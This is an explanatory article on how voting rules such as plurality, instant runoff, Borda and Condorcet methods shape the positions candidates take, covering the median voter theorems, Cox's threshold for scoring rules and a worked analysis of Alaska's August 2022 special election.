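# How voting systems change the positions candidates take

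## Voters, candidates and positions on a line

An electoral system is a rule that turns votes into winners. In British general elections, each voter marks one name, and the candidate with the most votes takes the seat. Australians rank the candidates for their House of Representatives, and lower rankings matter when nobody has a majority of first preferences. Candidates know the rule before they start to campaign, and it can influence which policies they adopt, which groups they court and whether they run at all. Much of the writing on electoral systems is about who would win under each rule, with the candidates taken as given. Economists and political scientists study how candidates respond to the rules using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. This work goes back to a 1929 paper by the American economist Harold Hotelling about the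 location of shops.

### The spatial model and the voting rules

Most of this research relies on a simplification called the spatial model. A line represents policy, from left to right or, more concretely, from the lowest level of public spending that anyone wants (0) to the highest (100). Each voter has a favorite point on the line, and each candidate's policy position is also a point on it. The candidates in an election and their positions make up the slate. Each voter prefers the candidate whose position is nearest to the voter's favorite point.

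The claim that voters prefer the nearest candidate rests on two assumptions about their preferences. The first is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a voter likes policies less and less as they move away from her favorite in either direction. The second is that they are symmetric, so that ten points too far left is as bad as ten points too far right. *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule* (Osborne 1995) treats symmetry as a convenience and single-peakedness as the central assumption. Under single-peakedness, voters disagree about which point is best but agree on the order of the points, so when three candidates stand at different points, nobody ranks the middle one last. This is plausible for an amount of money, since few people like both low and high spending better than moderate spending, but it is less obviously right for a whole party program.

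The main voting rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same election. Suppose 100 voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and there are three candidates: L at 30, M at 44 and R at 72. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest, so the borders between neighboring candidates' supporters lie halfway between them, at 37 and 58. The 37 voters to the left of 37 rank L first, M second and R last. The 21 voters between 37 and 58 rank M first; the 14 to the left of 51, the midpoint between L and R, rank L second, and the other 7 rank R second. The remaining 42 rank R first, M second and L last.

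Under plurality voting each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. That is R, with 42.

In instant runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. Until somebody has a majority of first-choice votes, the candidate with the fewest drops out. Each of that candidate's ballots then passes to the next remaining candidate on it. Here M drops out, 14 of her ballots pass to L and 7 to R, and L wins 51 to 49. A two-round runoff, in which the two leaders meet in a second election, gives the same result in this case.

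In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The outcome depends on the positions of voters and candidates, and on how close a candidate must be for a voter to approve. If every voter approves all candidates within 40 points of her, M wins with 80 approvals, against 70 for L and 68 for R. If every voter approves only her favorite, the approvals are the same as the plurality votes and R wins.

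A scoring rule gives candidates points for their place on each ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. Plurality voting is the simplest scoring rule, with one point for first place and none for any other. With three candidates, the Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, so M gets 121 points, R gets 91 and L gets 88.

The Condorcet winner is the candidate who beats every other candidate one to one. M beats L by 63 to 37 and R by 58 to 42, so M is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank three candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no candidate beats both of the others. These rankings cannot come from voters and candidates on a line, because the middle candidate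 would never be anyone's last choice, and here each candidate is someone's last choice.

### Two median voter theorems

On a line, the Condorcet winner depends only on the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side. Two results about this voter are called the "median voter theorem", one for fixed options and one for candidates who can change their positions. Osborne (2025) uses the name for both in *Models in Political Economy*.

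In 1948 the British economist Duncan Black published the theorem about fixed options, which concerns a committee choosing among a given set of motions. According to Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, he was looking for "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority", and he assumed that members vote according to their real valuations. He showed that if all members have single-peaked preferences, this motion is the median member's favorite. The proof is that the median member and everybody to her right prefer it to any motion on its left, and together they are a majority. Likewise, the median member and everybody to her left are a majority who prefer it to any motion on its right.

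If voters rank candidates by distance, then by much the same argument the candidate nearest to the median voter is the Condorcet winner, even when no candidate is exactly at the median. In the example, the median is 50. M is 6 points away from it, L is 20 and R is 22, so M is the Condorcet winner.

Black's theorem identifies the winner under a Condorcet method, but other rules can elect someone else. Plurality voting and IRV both failed to elect M above. The Borda count can also fail to elect the Condorcet winner on a line, as an example of Osborne's shows. Five options lie in the order a, b, c, d, e. Two voters rank them b-a-c-d-e, one ranks them c-b-a-d-e and two rank them d-c-b-e-a. All the preferences are single-peaked, and the median voter's favorite is c, which beats b by three votes to two. Yet b wins the Borda count by 15 points to 14, because the two voters on the left place a between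 b and c, which doubles b's lead over c on their ballots.

The theorem also requires policy to have a single dimension. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out that Black's result does not carry over to contests with several dimensions, such as when candidates disagree about both taxes and immigration. They prove a weaker result for that case. Under certain conditions on the electorate, no proposal can beat the average voter's favorite if a challenger needs 64 percent of the votes.

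The theorem about moving candidates starts from Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929), which describes two shops on a street whose customers live along it and pay for transport. The second shopkeeper to arrive does best to set up right beside the first, on the side with more customers, because everyone on that side will then come to her. Hotelling saw the same pattern in American politics, where each party "strives to make its platform as much like the other's as possible". His example was the Democrats, who had once opposed protective tariffs but had drifted to almost the same position as the Republicans. They did not need to worry about losing convinced free-traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans, and they could win votes from people in between.

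Anthony Downs developed the idea in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Political scientists now call it the Hotelling–Downs model, although Osborne notes that neither man wrote down exactly this game. In the game, two candidates choose positions at the same time. Each cares only about winning and prefers a tie to a loss. They know how the voters' favorite positions are distributed, and every voter votes for the nearer candidate.

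Suppose the voters again lie evenly between 0 and 100 and the candidates stand at 30 and 60. The border is at 45, so the candidate at 60 wins by 55 to 45. If the loser moves from 30 to 58, the border moves to 59 and she wins by 59 to 41. Her rival then has a reason to move, perhaps to 56, and so on. The moves can stop at an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

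1. No candidate loses in an equilibrium, because a loser could copy the winner's position and tie. So any equilibrium is a tie.
2. If the candidates tie and they are not both at 50, either of them can move to 50 and win. From 30 and 70, for example, the candidate at 30 moves to 50, the border shifts from 50 to 60, and she has 60 percent. If both stand at 40, one of them moves to 50 and has 55 percent.
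3. If both are at 50, any move loses. A candidate who shifts to 48 puts the border at 49 and gets 49 percent.

Both candidates therefore stand at 50, and this is the only equilibrium. The result does not require voters to be evenly spread. If 49 percent of voters sit at 10, 2 percent at 50 and 49 percent at 90, the two candidates still meet at 50, although it is almost nobody's favorite policy. According to Osborne's survey, the outcome is the same when the candidates choose in turn.

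Real candidates may not reach an equilibrium. The usual defense of the concept is that people learn what to expect by playing the same game many times against many opponents, as pedestrians learn on which side to pass each other. Osborne thinks this fits many elections poorly. It is less of a concern in this game because a candidate at 50 ties if her rival is also there and wins if the rival is anywhere else, so she doesn't need to guess correctly what her rival will do.

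Osborne's more general result connects the two theorems and holds for any set of positions, whether or not they lie on a line. When two candidates care only about winning, a pair of positions is an equilibrium exactly when each position is a Condorcet winner among all available positions. On a line, Black's theorem gives the Condorcet winner, and the Hotelling–Downs result follows. With two or more dimensions there is usually no Condorcet winner, and then no pair of positions is stable, because for any platform there is another that would beat it.

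The theorems can imply different outcomes for the same election. Suppose that L at 30 and R at 72 are the only candidates. If they cannot move, L wins by 51 to 49 because L is nearer to the median voter, and policy ends up at 30. If they can move, both move to the median and policy ends up at 50. Whether parties converge like this in practice is an empirical question, and there are good theoretical reasons why they may not, including candidates' own convictions and their uncertainty about where the median lies.

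### Who is choosing

So far every voter has voted sincerely, following her true preferences without regard to who is likely to win. Strategic voting means casting the ballot one expects to give the best result, even if it misstates one's preferences. In the plurality election above, R won with 42 votes to L's 37 and M's 21. The 14 supporters of M who prefer L to R might see that M has no chance and vote for L, who would then win with 51.

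Miller considers elections in which everybody expects two of the candidates to be competitive. A voter then changes her ballot strategically only if she clearly prefers one of them to the other and her sincere ballot does not fully express that preference. M's supporters are in this situation under plurality voting, because each has only one vote and a vote for M does not show whether the voter prefers L or R.

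No reasonable rule removes the temptation altogether. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules with three or more candidates under which voters may submit any ranking without ties, exactly one candidate wins, and a candidate whom everybody ranks first is sure to win. If no voter can get a better result under such a rule by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other ballots are, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favorite always wins.

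The result extends to other kinds of ballot. Suppose a rule used such a ballot and every voter always had a best way to fill it in, regardless of what others did. Voters could then report their rankings to a clerk, who would fill in the best ballots for them. This would be a ranking rule under which nobody gains by lying, so by the theorem it would be a dictatorship, provided it elects unanimous favorites. The theorem does not show how often voters could gain by misreporting, or whether they would notice the chance.

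The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking, but their rankings may be more limited when the options are positions on a line. Suppose five voters with favorite points 10, 20, 50, 70 and 90 each report a point, and the median report wins. If all five are honest, the result is 50. The voter at 20 would like a lower result, but reporting 0 leaves the median at 50, and reporting 60 raises it to 60, which is worse for her. She can only move the result further from her favorite, so she has no reason to misreport, and the same is true of the other four. This depends on preferences being single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes a position less the further it lies from her favorite in either direction. Osborne notes that the designer of a voting system can hardly know that everyone's preferences have this form.

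In a one-sided model, the candidates are fixed and only the voters choose, by deciding how to fill in their ballots. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about a model of this kind. In a two-sided model, the candidates also choose, in response to the voting rule and to each other. The voters may be strategic or sincere. The Hotelling–Downs game is two-sided because its candidates choose, even though its voters are sincere and Osborne does not treat them as players.

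In the IRV election above, L beat R by 51 to 49. If the candidates and their positions are fixed, 11 of R's supporters could have changed the result by ranking M first. M would then have had 32 first places to R's 31, so R would have dropped out, and M, whom these voters prefer to L, would have beaten L by 63 to 37. If candidates can move, R has a simpler remedy and can stand at 68 instead of 72. M still drops out first, but the border between L and R shifts from 51 to 49, so R wins by 51 to 49 without any voter misstating a preference. L then has a reason to move too.

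The literature mostly uses terms other than "one-sided" and "two-sided". Economists write of "electoral competition" when candidates choose positions, and call candidates or platforms "endogenous" when the model determines who runs or where they stand. The distinction also appears in *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy* (2015), which covers separately the cases in which only voters, only candidates, or both behave strategically. In *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, Grofman's list of ways to manipulate a committee includes both adding or deleting alternatives and misstating one's preferences. Electowiki's *Tactical voting* uses "one-sided strategy" in an unrelated sense, to mean that only one faction of voters votes strategically.

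### Two candidates, or more

With only two candidates and sincere voters, the standard voting rules all elect the candidate whom a majority prefers. Under plurality voting, the candidate with more votes has a majority. Under IRV, one candidate has a majority of first places in the first round, so no one is eliminated. A scoring rule gives more points for a first place than for a second, so the candidate with more first places wins. A Condorcet method elects the winner of the only one-to-one contest.

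Under approval voting, a voter who approves both candidates or neither leaves the gap between them unchanged. Anyone who wants her preference to count therefore approves only the candidate she prefers, and the majority's choice wins again. The result can differ if voters judge candidates by a fixed standard. With candidates at 30 and 60 and voters who approve anyone within 30 points, each candidate gets 60 approvals and they tie, although 55 of the 100 voters prefer the one at 60.

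A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952, and that Osborne presents at the start of his textbook, gives a deeper reason for the agreement. Majority rule is the only rule for two candidates that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and makes a tied candidate the winner if a single voter shifts toward her.

The Hotelling–Downs result therefore holds equally for IRV, the Borda count and Condorcet methods, and for approval voting if voters approve only the candidate they prefer, though textbooks often present it as a result about plurality voting. Differences between the rules can appear only when a third candidate runs or might run. The possibility alone is enough, because a newcomer can win under one rule and lose under another. If two candidates stand at 50 and a newcomer enters at 52, she wins under plurality voting with 49 percent against 25.5 percent for each of them.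 Under IRV, one of the two is eliminated after the first count and the other beats her by 51 to 49.

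## What a comparison misses when candidates' positions are held fixed

Studies that compare voting systems usually start from a set of candidates and work out whom each rule would elect. The candidates may come from a random number generator, an opinion survey or a real election, but they are the same for every rule. These studies therefore leave out any effect of the rule on the candidates themselves, including the positions they take.

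### How researchers compare rules

One method is to simulate elections on a computer, which places voters and candidates at random, often drawing both from the same bell curve, ranks the candidates for each voter by distance, and counts the ballots under several rules. The simplest score is Condorcet efficiency, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which a rule elects that candidate. With a bell curve on a line and three random candidates, plurality voting elects the Condorcet winner about 71 percent of the time, IRV 85 percent and the Borda count 88 percent. With ten candidates, the figures fall to about 21, 32 and 74 percent. Condorcet methods score 100 percent by definition.

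Condorcet efficiency treats all failures alike, whether the wrong winner is slightly or much worse than the right one. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, therefore used it together with a second score, social utility efficiency. Utility is a number for how well a candidate suits a voter. In the spatial model it falls with distance, so the simplest version is the distance with a minus sign. The formula is:

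social utility efficiency = (winner − average) / (best − average)

Here "winner" is the voters' average utility from the candidate the rule elects, "best" is their average utility from the candidate who would give them the highest average, and "average" is their average utility from a randomly chosen candidate. All three are averaged over many simulated elections. A rule that always elects the best candidate scores 100 percent, and one that does only as well as random choice scores zero.

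In the election with L at 30, M at 44 and R at 72, voters are on average 29 points from L, 25.4 from M and 29.8 from R, and the mean of these distances is 28.1. Under the formula, a Condorcet method elects M and scores 100 percent, IRV elects L and scores −34 percent, and plurality voting elects R and scores −66 percent. Over many elections most rules score well above zero. In Merrill's simulations the Borda count did well on both measures. So did Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, the Borda winner, and the Coombs rule, which resembles IRV but removes the candidate with the most last places. Plurality voting did badly, and approval voting, runoffs and IRV came in between.

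The formula compares the winner only with the other candidates on the same slate. Suppose the candidates stand at 45, 50 and 56. IRV elects the one at 45, who is an average of 25.25 points from voters, and scores −23 percent, because the candidates are so close together that small differences in distance change the score a lot. If the candidates stand at 10, 20 and 90, IRV elects the one at 20, who is an average of 34 points from voters, and scores 100 percent. Yet voters are better off in the first election, where the winner is almost nine points closer to them on average. So if a rule led all the candidates to take worse positions, its score could still rise.

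Merrill (1985), in *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, varied how widely the candidates were scattered compared with the voters. The simulation took this scatter as an input, but if candidates respond to the voting rule, the scatter would be a result that differs from rule to rule. Simulations in the 1984 paper had already suggested that under plurality voting, runoffs and IRV, candidates who want to win would not all end up at the median.

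In some simulations, candidates have no positions to change. The "impartial culture" model, for example, makes each voter equally likely to have any ranking of the candidates. The model is still in use. *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) uses it alongside spatial simulations and real ballots.

Another kind of score measures how often voters could gain from strategic voting. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 rules on elections built from the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians. They treated every set of three politicians in a survey as an election, which gave them 126,637 elections. For each rule they calculated the share of elections in which, if everyone voted sincerely, no group of voters could elect someone they all preferred to the winner by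 changing their ballots. The share was 98 percent for IRV, 85 percent for minimax (a Condorcet method), 77 percent for plurality voting, 72 percent for approval voting and 62 percent for the Borda count. They also calculated how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating, which was 90 percent of the time for plurality voting, 94 percent for IRV and 95 percent for the other three.

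The voters in these tests may be strategic, but the politicians and their positions are fixed. The politicians had built their careers under Germany's electoral system, and the study tests 54 other rules with the same politicians. When the scores for electing the best candidate are as close as 94 and 95 percent, even a small effect of the rule on who runs or what they stand for could matter more than the difference in how votes are counted. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) partly relaxed this assumption by also measuring how often each rule gives losing candidates a reason to enter or leave a race. Plurality voting was the most vulnerable to strategic exit.

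The last method is to recount real ranked ballots under another rule. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, studied 182 American elections and concluded that most of IRV's theoretical weaknesses rarely appear in practice. According to Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, they found only two elections in which IRV failed to elect a Condorcet winner, and one that had no Condorcet winner. A larger recount, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, covers about 4,000 elections, some 2,000 of them political ones in the United States, Australia and Scotland. IRV and Condorcet methods agreed in the overwhelming majority, and the institute's researchers concluded that the choice between them "will make little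 practical difference".

The recount alone does not support that conclusion, because its candidates all ran under the rules actually in force. Recounting also requires assuming that voters would have filled in their ballots the same way under different rules. Simulations can make the same choice look different. Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, for which the research firm simulated over half a million US Senate elections from survey data, reports a "stark, consistent performance gap" between Condorcet methods and other rules. The two projects used different measures, but they also used different slates of candidates, and a rule that performs badly only with some kinds of slate will look good or bad depending on how common those slates are.

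### Two parts of the effect

It helps to split the effect of a change of rule into two parts. Suppose a country replaces rule R with rule S. Let P(R, c) be the winner's position when rule R counts the votes on slate c. Let c_R be the slate that forms under rule R and c_S the one that forms under rule S. Then:

P(S, c_S) − P(R, c_R) = [P(S, c_R) − P(R, c_R)] + [P(S, c_S) − P(S, c_R)]

A new voting rule can change an election's outcome in two ways. It can produce a different result from the same candidates with the same positions, and it can change which candidates run or what positions they take. Recounts under the new rule estimate the first effect and treat the second as zero. Simulations also treat the second effect as zero, but they use artificial candidates.

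With L, M and R running, plurality voting elects R at 72 and a Condorcet method elects M at 44, so the first part of the effect is −28. If the candidates then move until the winner stands at the median, 50, the second part is +6 and the whole effect is −22. Both changes bring the winner closer to the median voter, from 22 points away to 6 and then to zero. In this case, the recount with fixed positions accounts for 16 of those 22 points.

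The split could also change the slate first and the rule second, and the two parts would then usually have different sizes. The order above suits recounts because c_R is the slate that actually ran. The other slate, c_S, is harder to know because it has to be inferred from experience elsewhere or from a model of how candidates behave, and a model may have several equilibria or none.

Changing the voting system can have no effect while candidates' positions are fixed, yet a large effect once candidates respond to the new rules. Suppose that voters are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and two candidates stand at 30 and 70. They tie, 50 to 50, and recounting the ballots under another standard rule changes nothing, because the standard rules agree when there are only two candidates. Now suppose a third candidate considers entering at 50. That candidate would win the voters between 40 and 60, so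 the shares would be 40, 20 and 40.

Under plurality voting, the newcomer at 50 loses. Under IRV she is eliminated first, her votes divide equally, and the candidates at 30 and 70 tie again. Under a Condorcet method she wins, because she beats each of them by 60 to 40. The Borda count would also elect her, with 120 points against 90 for each of the others. So although a recount without her shows no difference between IRV and a Condorcet method, policy ends up at 30 or 70 under IRV and at 50 under a Condorcet method. This assumes that someone is willing to stand in the middle when she can win and stays out when she can't.

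This example shows which slates survive entry, but not that candidates would settle at 30 and 70. That pair is not an equilibrium under any of these rules, because either candidate can win by moving to the median. Many other pairs survive entry too. If two candidates stand equally far from 50 on opposite sides, no single newcomer can win outright under plurality voting as long as the left one is anywhere from 17 to just short of 50. Under IRV the range starts at 25, because a newcomer just inside a candidate at 20 can push that candidate out in the first round and inherit her votes. Under a Condorcet method any newcomer between the two wins, so the only such pair that survives has both candidates at 50.

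IRV's Condorcet efficiency can be high either because it treats central candidates well or because central candidates who expect to lose under it don't run. Recounts of the ballots can't show which. Two failures in 182 elections are therefore good evidence about how IRV performed with the candidates who ran in those American elections, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened under a Condorcet method, when different candidates might have run.

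### Alaska, August 2022

On August 16, 2022, Alaska held its first election under instant-runoff voting (IRV), a special election for the US House seat left vacant by Don Young's death. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, worked out how many voters cast each kind of ballot.

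| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, since on the same ballots he beats Peltola head-to-head by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. These totals count only voters who ranked one of the two above the other. Many voters ranked only one candidate, and 87,859 is less than 47 percent of all the ballots.

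With these candidates, a Condorcet method would have elected Begich and plurality voting would have elected Peltola. The result under approval voting is harder to work out because rankings don't show how many candidates a voter would approve. Clelland assumes that people who ranked one candidate would approve only that one, and that some fraction of the others would also approve their second choice. If that fraction were the same for all groups, it would have to be a little over a third for Begich to beat Peltola. In six three-candidate races for alderman in St. Louis that used approval voting, voters approved only 1.1 or 1.2 candidates on average, so Clelland thinks Peltola would probably have won. STAR voting, in which voters score candidates from 0 to 5 and the same ballots decide a runoff between the two with the highest totals, would almost certainly have elected Begich.

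All of this takes the three candidates as given, but the voting rules helped determine who ran. Two Republicans could run because Alaska had replaced party primaries with a single open primary from which four candidates advance. Under the old system the Republicans would normally have nominated one candidate, so the plurality recount uses a set of candidates that plurality voting would probably not have produced. The independent Al Gross would have been a fourth candidate, but he withdrew before the vote.

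The result also depended on how the three campaigned. Begich trailed Palin by 5,163 first-place votes. If he had won over 2,600 of her supporters, she would have been eliminated and he would have beaten Peltola. So he could have won under IRV with a slightly different appeal to Republicans. Peltola could have lost by gaining support. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that if 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had put Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won.

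In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) see three main options that Palin and Peltola might have had if Alaska had used a Condorcet method and polls had shown Begich ahead.

1. They could move to Begich's position. Peltola lost to him by 8,408 votes one to one, so she needed to change the minds of about 4,200 people who preferred him. If she kept her other voters, she would then have been the Condorcet winner. Begich would of course have had reason to respond.
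2. They could ask their supporters to "bury" Begich, ranking him last whatever they really thought. Suppose that 18,800 of the 47,407 people who voted for Peltola with Begich second had put Palin second instead. Palin would then have beaten Begich, Begich would still have beaten Peltola, and Peltola would still have beaten Palin, so there would have been no Condorcet winner. Under minimax, which in that case elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, Peltola would have needed about half of the 47,407 to do this in order to win.
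3. They could ask their supporters to rank nobody but them. If about 8,500 more of Palin's voters had done so, Begich would have lost enough second places for Peltola to become the Condorcet winner. Palin gains little from that, though McCune and colleagues suggest that she might prefer some chance against Peltola to almost none against Begich.

Palin did ask her supporters to rank only her, and 36 percent did. The first option would bring the candidates closer together, as in the Hotelling–Downs model. The other two would change the ballots but not the candidates' positions, and if they worked, a Condorcet method might not have elected Begich even with the same three candidates. McCune and colleagues think it is probably impossible to foresee how candidates, parties and voters would respond until some jurisdiction uses a Condorcet method.

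Voters' rankings can also change a good deal while the voting rule stays the same. In November 2022 the same three candidates ran again, along with a Libertarian who won 2 percent. Peltola, now the incumbent, won again, and this time she was the Condorcet winner, with about 55 percent against each Republican. The share of her voters who ranked Begich above Palin fell from 62 percent in August to 42 percent in November, and the share of Begich's voters who ranked Peltola above Palin fell from 29 to 12 percent. Because rankings of the same candidates can shift this much in three months, the recount of the August election describes only the ballots cast that day, and forecasting results under another rule requires further assumptions.

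### The case for holding the slate fixed

Holding the candidates and their positions fixed isolates the effect of the counting rule. If they changed too, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the counting. The ballots from Alaska show beyond reasonable doubt that IRV and a Condorcet method would have elected different people from the same votes, but no comparable evidence exists about the campaign Peltola would have run under a Condorcet method.

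The other reason to hold positions fixed is that candidates may not be good strategists. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) give this defense in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*. They say that their results do not depend on whether candidates can find the best positions in practice, and that later work on strategy can build on an understanding of the rules themselves. A model in which candidates choose their positions has to assume what they want, what they know about the voters and how far they can move, and it can be wrong about each. Peltola, for example, could hardly have adopted a Republican's program, however many votes she might have gained. Soon after a change of rule, when most politicians still have the same records and allies, the effect with positions held fixed may well be most of the total effect.

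This defense works better for some kinds of results than for others. Some results, such as Black's theorem, hold for every slate of candidates on a line. Tomlinson and colleagues prove a similar result for IRV: if voters are spread evenly along the line, the winner comes from the middle two-thirds whenever at least one candidate stands there. Candidates cannot undo such results by moving, although the results don't show whether anyone will choose to stand near the middle. Averages over random slates are less secure. An 85 percent Condorcet efficiency for IRV depends on how often the simulation places candidates where IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner, and real candidates may take those positions more or less often than the simulation does.

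## How points for first and last places push candidates together or apart

With three or more candidates, the positions they take depend on the voting rule. For scoring rules, one number determines whether they can all settle on the same position. The political scientist Gary Cox derived this number in 1987. In his model, as in the Hotelling–Downs game, voters are sincere and candidates choose positions simultaneously. But the model allows any fixed number of candidates, K, and each tries to collect as many points as possible. A voter's first choice gets s1 points, her second choice s2, and so on down to sK for her last choice. Voters rank candidates at the same position in random order.

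Voting systems differ in how much a candidate gains by moving up one place on a ballot. Under plurality voting, only the step from second place to first earns a point. Under antiplurality voting, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against her wins. This is equivalent to giving one point for every place except the last, so only the step out of last place helps. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, calls rules like plurality "best-rewarding" and rules like antiplurality "worst-punishing". The Borda count lies exactly between them, because every step up is worth one point.

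Candidates who need first places benefit from finding voters whom no rival serves. This creates a centrifugal incentive, which draws candidates away from the middle of the electorate and from each other. Candidates who need to avoid last places have a centripetal incentive to stay close to their rivals, so that nobody singles them out as the worst.

### The Cox threshold

Suppose all K candidates stand at the same point x, and a share F of the voters lies to the left of x. The voters rank the candidates in random order, so each candidate gets the average score per voter, (s1 + s2 + … + sK) / K. Now one candidate takes a small step to the left. Everyone to the left of x ranks her first. Everyone to the right ranks her last, because all her rivals are slightly nearer. Her score per voter is now:

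s1 × F + sK × (1 − F)

The step gains her nothing if this is no more than the average score, which means:

F ≤ (average − sK) / (s1 − sK)

A step to the right gives the same condition for 1 − F. The Cox threshold is defined as:

c = (s1 − average) / (s1 − sK)

The right-hand side of the condition on F equals 1 − c, so the two conditions together are:

c ≤ F ≤ 1 − c

A candidate who leaves the group never does better with a long step than with a short one, because the border between her voters and the group's moves with her and she gets fewer first places. The candidates can therefore all stay at x exactly when the share of voters to the left of x lies between c and 1 − c. If c is above 1/2, no position meets this condition, so there is no convergent equilibrium. If c is 1/2, only the median meets it. If c is below 1/2, a range of positions around the median does.

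The threshold compares the drop in points from first place to the average place with the drop from first place to last. It would be the same if the candidates cared only about winning, because the total number of points is fixed, so a candidate who moves away from the group beats the others exactly when her score is above average. Karpov, Lev and Obraztsova also note in *Hotelling-Downs Equilibria* that convergent equilibria do not depend on which of these aims candidates have.

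| Rule | Points | Average score | c | Where all K candidates can stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, …, 0 | 1/K | 1 − 1/K | Nowhere, if K is 3 or more |
| Borda count | K − 1, K − 2, …, 0 | (K − 1)/2 | 1/2 | At the median |
| Antiplurality | 1, …, 1, 0 | 1 − 1/K | 1/K | Anywhere with at least 1/K of the voters on each side |

With two candidates, c is 1/2 under all three rules, which again gives the median result. With three candidates, c depends on the rule. Suppose 100 voters are spread evenly between 0 and 100, all three candidates stand at 50, and one moves to 49. The border between that candidate's voters and the others' is then at 49.5.

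- Under plurality voting she gets 49.5 votes and the others get 25.25 each. She had a third of the votes before, so the step pays.
- Under the Borda count she gets two points from each of 49.5 voters, 99 in all, down from 100. The others rise to 100.5 each and she loses.
- Under antiplurality voting, 50.5 voters vote against her and 24.75 against each of the others. She loses badly.

With three candidates, if a first place is worth 1 point, a second place α and a last place 0, then c = (2 − α)/3. This is at most 1/2 only if α is at least 1/2, so candidates can settle on the same position only if a second place is worth at least half as much as a first.

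A low threshold can let candidates cluster away from the center. Under antiplurality voting, three candidates can all stay at 40, even though 60 percent of voters want policy to move right. If one candidate moves to 41, she becomes the favorite of 59.5 voters, but the other 40.5 all vote against her. The 59.5 split their negative votes between her two rivals, 29.75 each, so she loses. With ten candidates, all of them can stay together at any position from 10 to 90.

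Myerson shows this with a simpler model with only two policies, Left and Right. He asks how large a share of voters can prefer Left while all K candidates still offer Right. The answer is 1 − c. If that is less than half, as under plurality voting with three or more candidates, a candidate with a minority policy may win. If it is more than half, all the candidates may ignore a majority. Myerson therefore considers 1/2 the ideal value, and he points out that approval voting has it, like the Borda count.

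Approval voting has no fixed list of points, because voters decide how many candidates to approve. In Myerson's model, suppose every voter approves all the candidates who offer the policy she prefers. If all the candidates offer Right and one switches to Left, that candidate gets approvals from everyone who prefers Left, and each of the others gets approvals from everyone who prefers Right. The larger group wins, however many candidates there are. Cox showed that when positions lie on a line, the only equilibrium under any Condorcet method also has all the candidates at the median.

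### Equilibria with candidates spread out

If c is above 1/2, there is no equilibrium in which all candidates share a position, and there may be no other equilibrium either. In any equilibrium with several positions, at least two candidates must stand at each of the outermost ones, because a lone candidate on the far left could move right, keep all her first places and gain more. Three candidates are too few for this, so they have no spread-out equilibrium. Under plurality voting, three candidates have no convergent equilibrium either, so one of them can always gain by moving. Since an equilibrium may not exist, *Nearly Tight Bounds on Approximate Equilibria in Spatial Competition on the Line* (2024) studies how close to one vote-seeking candidates can get.

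With four candidates and voters spread evenly along the line, plurality voting has exactly one equilibrium, in which two candidates stand at 25, two stand at 75, and each gets 25 votes. A candidate who moves into the gap between the pairs gets half the gap, which is still 25 votes. One who moves outward gets fewer than 25, and one who joins the other pair shares 50 votes with two rivals. With five candidates, two stand at 16.7, one at 50 and two at 83.3. The middle candidate wins with 33.3 votes, against 16.7 for each of the others. Adding a fifth candidate therefore moves the winner from 25 or 75 to the median. With six or more candidates, there are infinitely many equilibria.

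Small changes to the rule can remove these equilibria. *Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules* (Cahan, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, 2013) studies which scoring rules have them, again for voters spread evenly along the line and candidates who seek points. One of its examples is plurality voting with a small score for second place. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point and a second place 0.1, and four candidates stand in pairs at 25 and 75. Each has 27.5 points. If one of the candidates at 25 moves to 74, she still has 25 first places, as she would anywhere in the gap. She also gets second places from the 49.5 voters nearest the candidate still at 25, which raises her score to 29.95. The pairs break up, the candidates can't all settle at one point either because c is 0.725, and no equilibrium exists.

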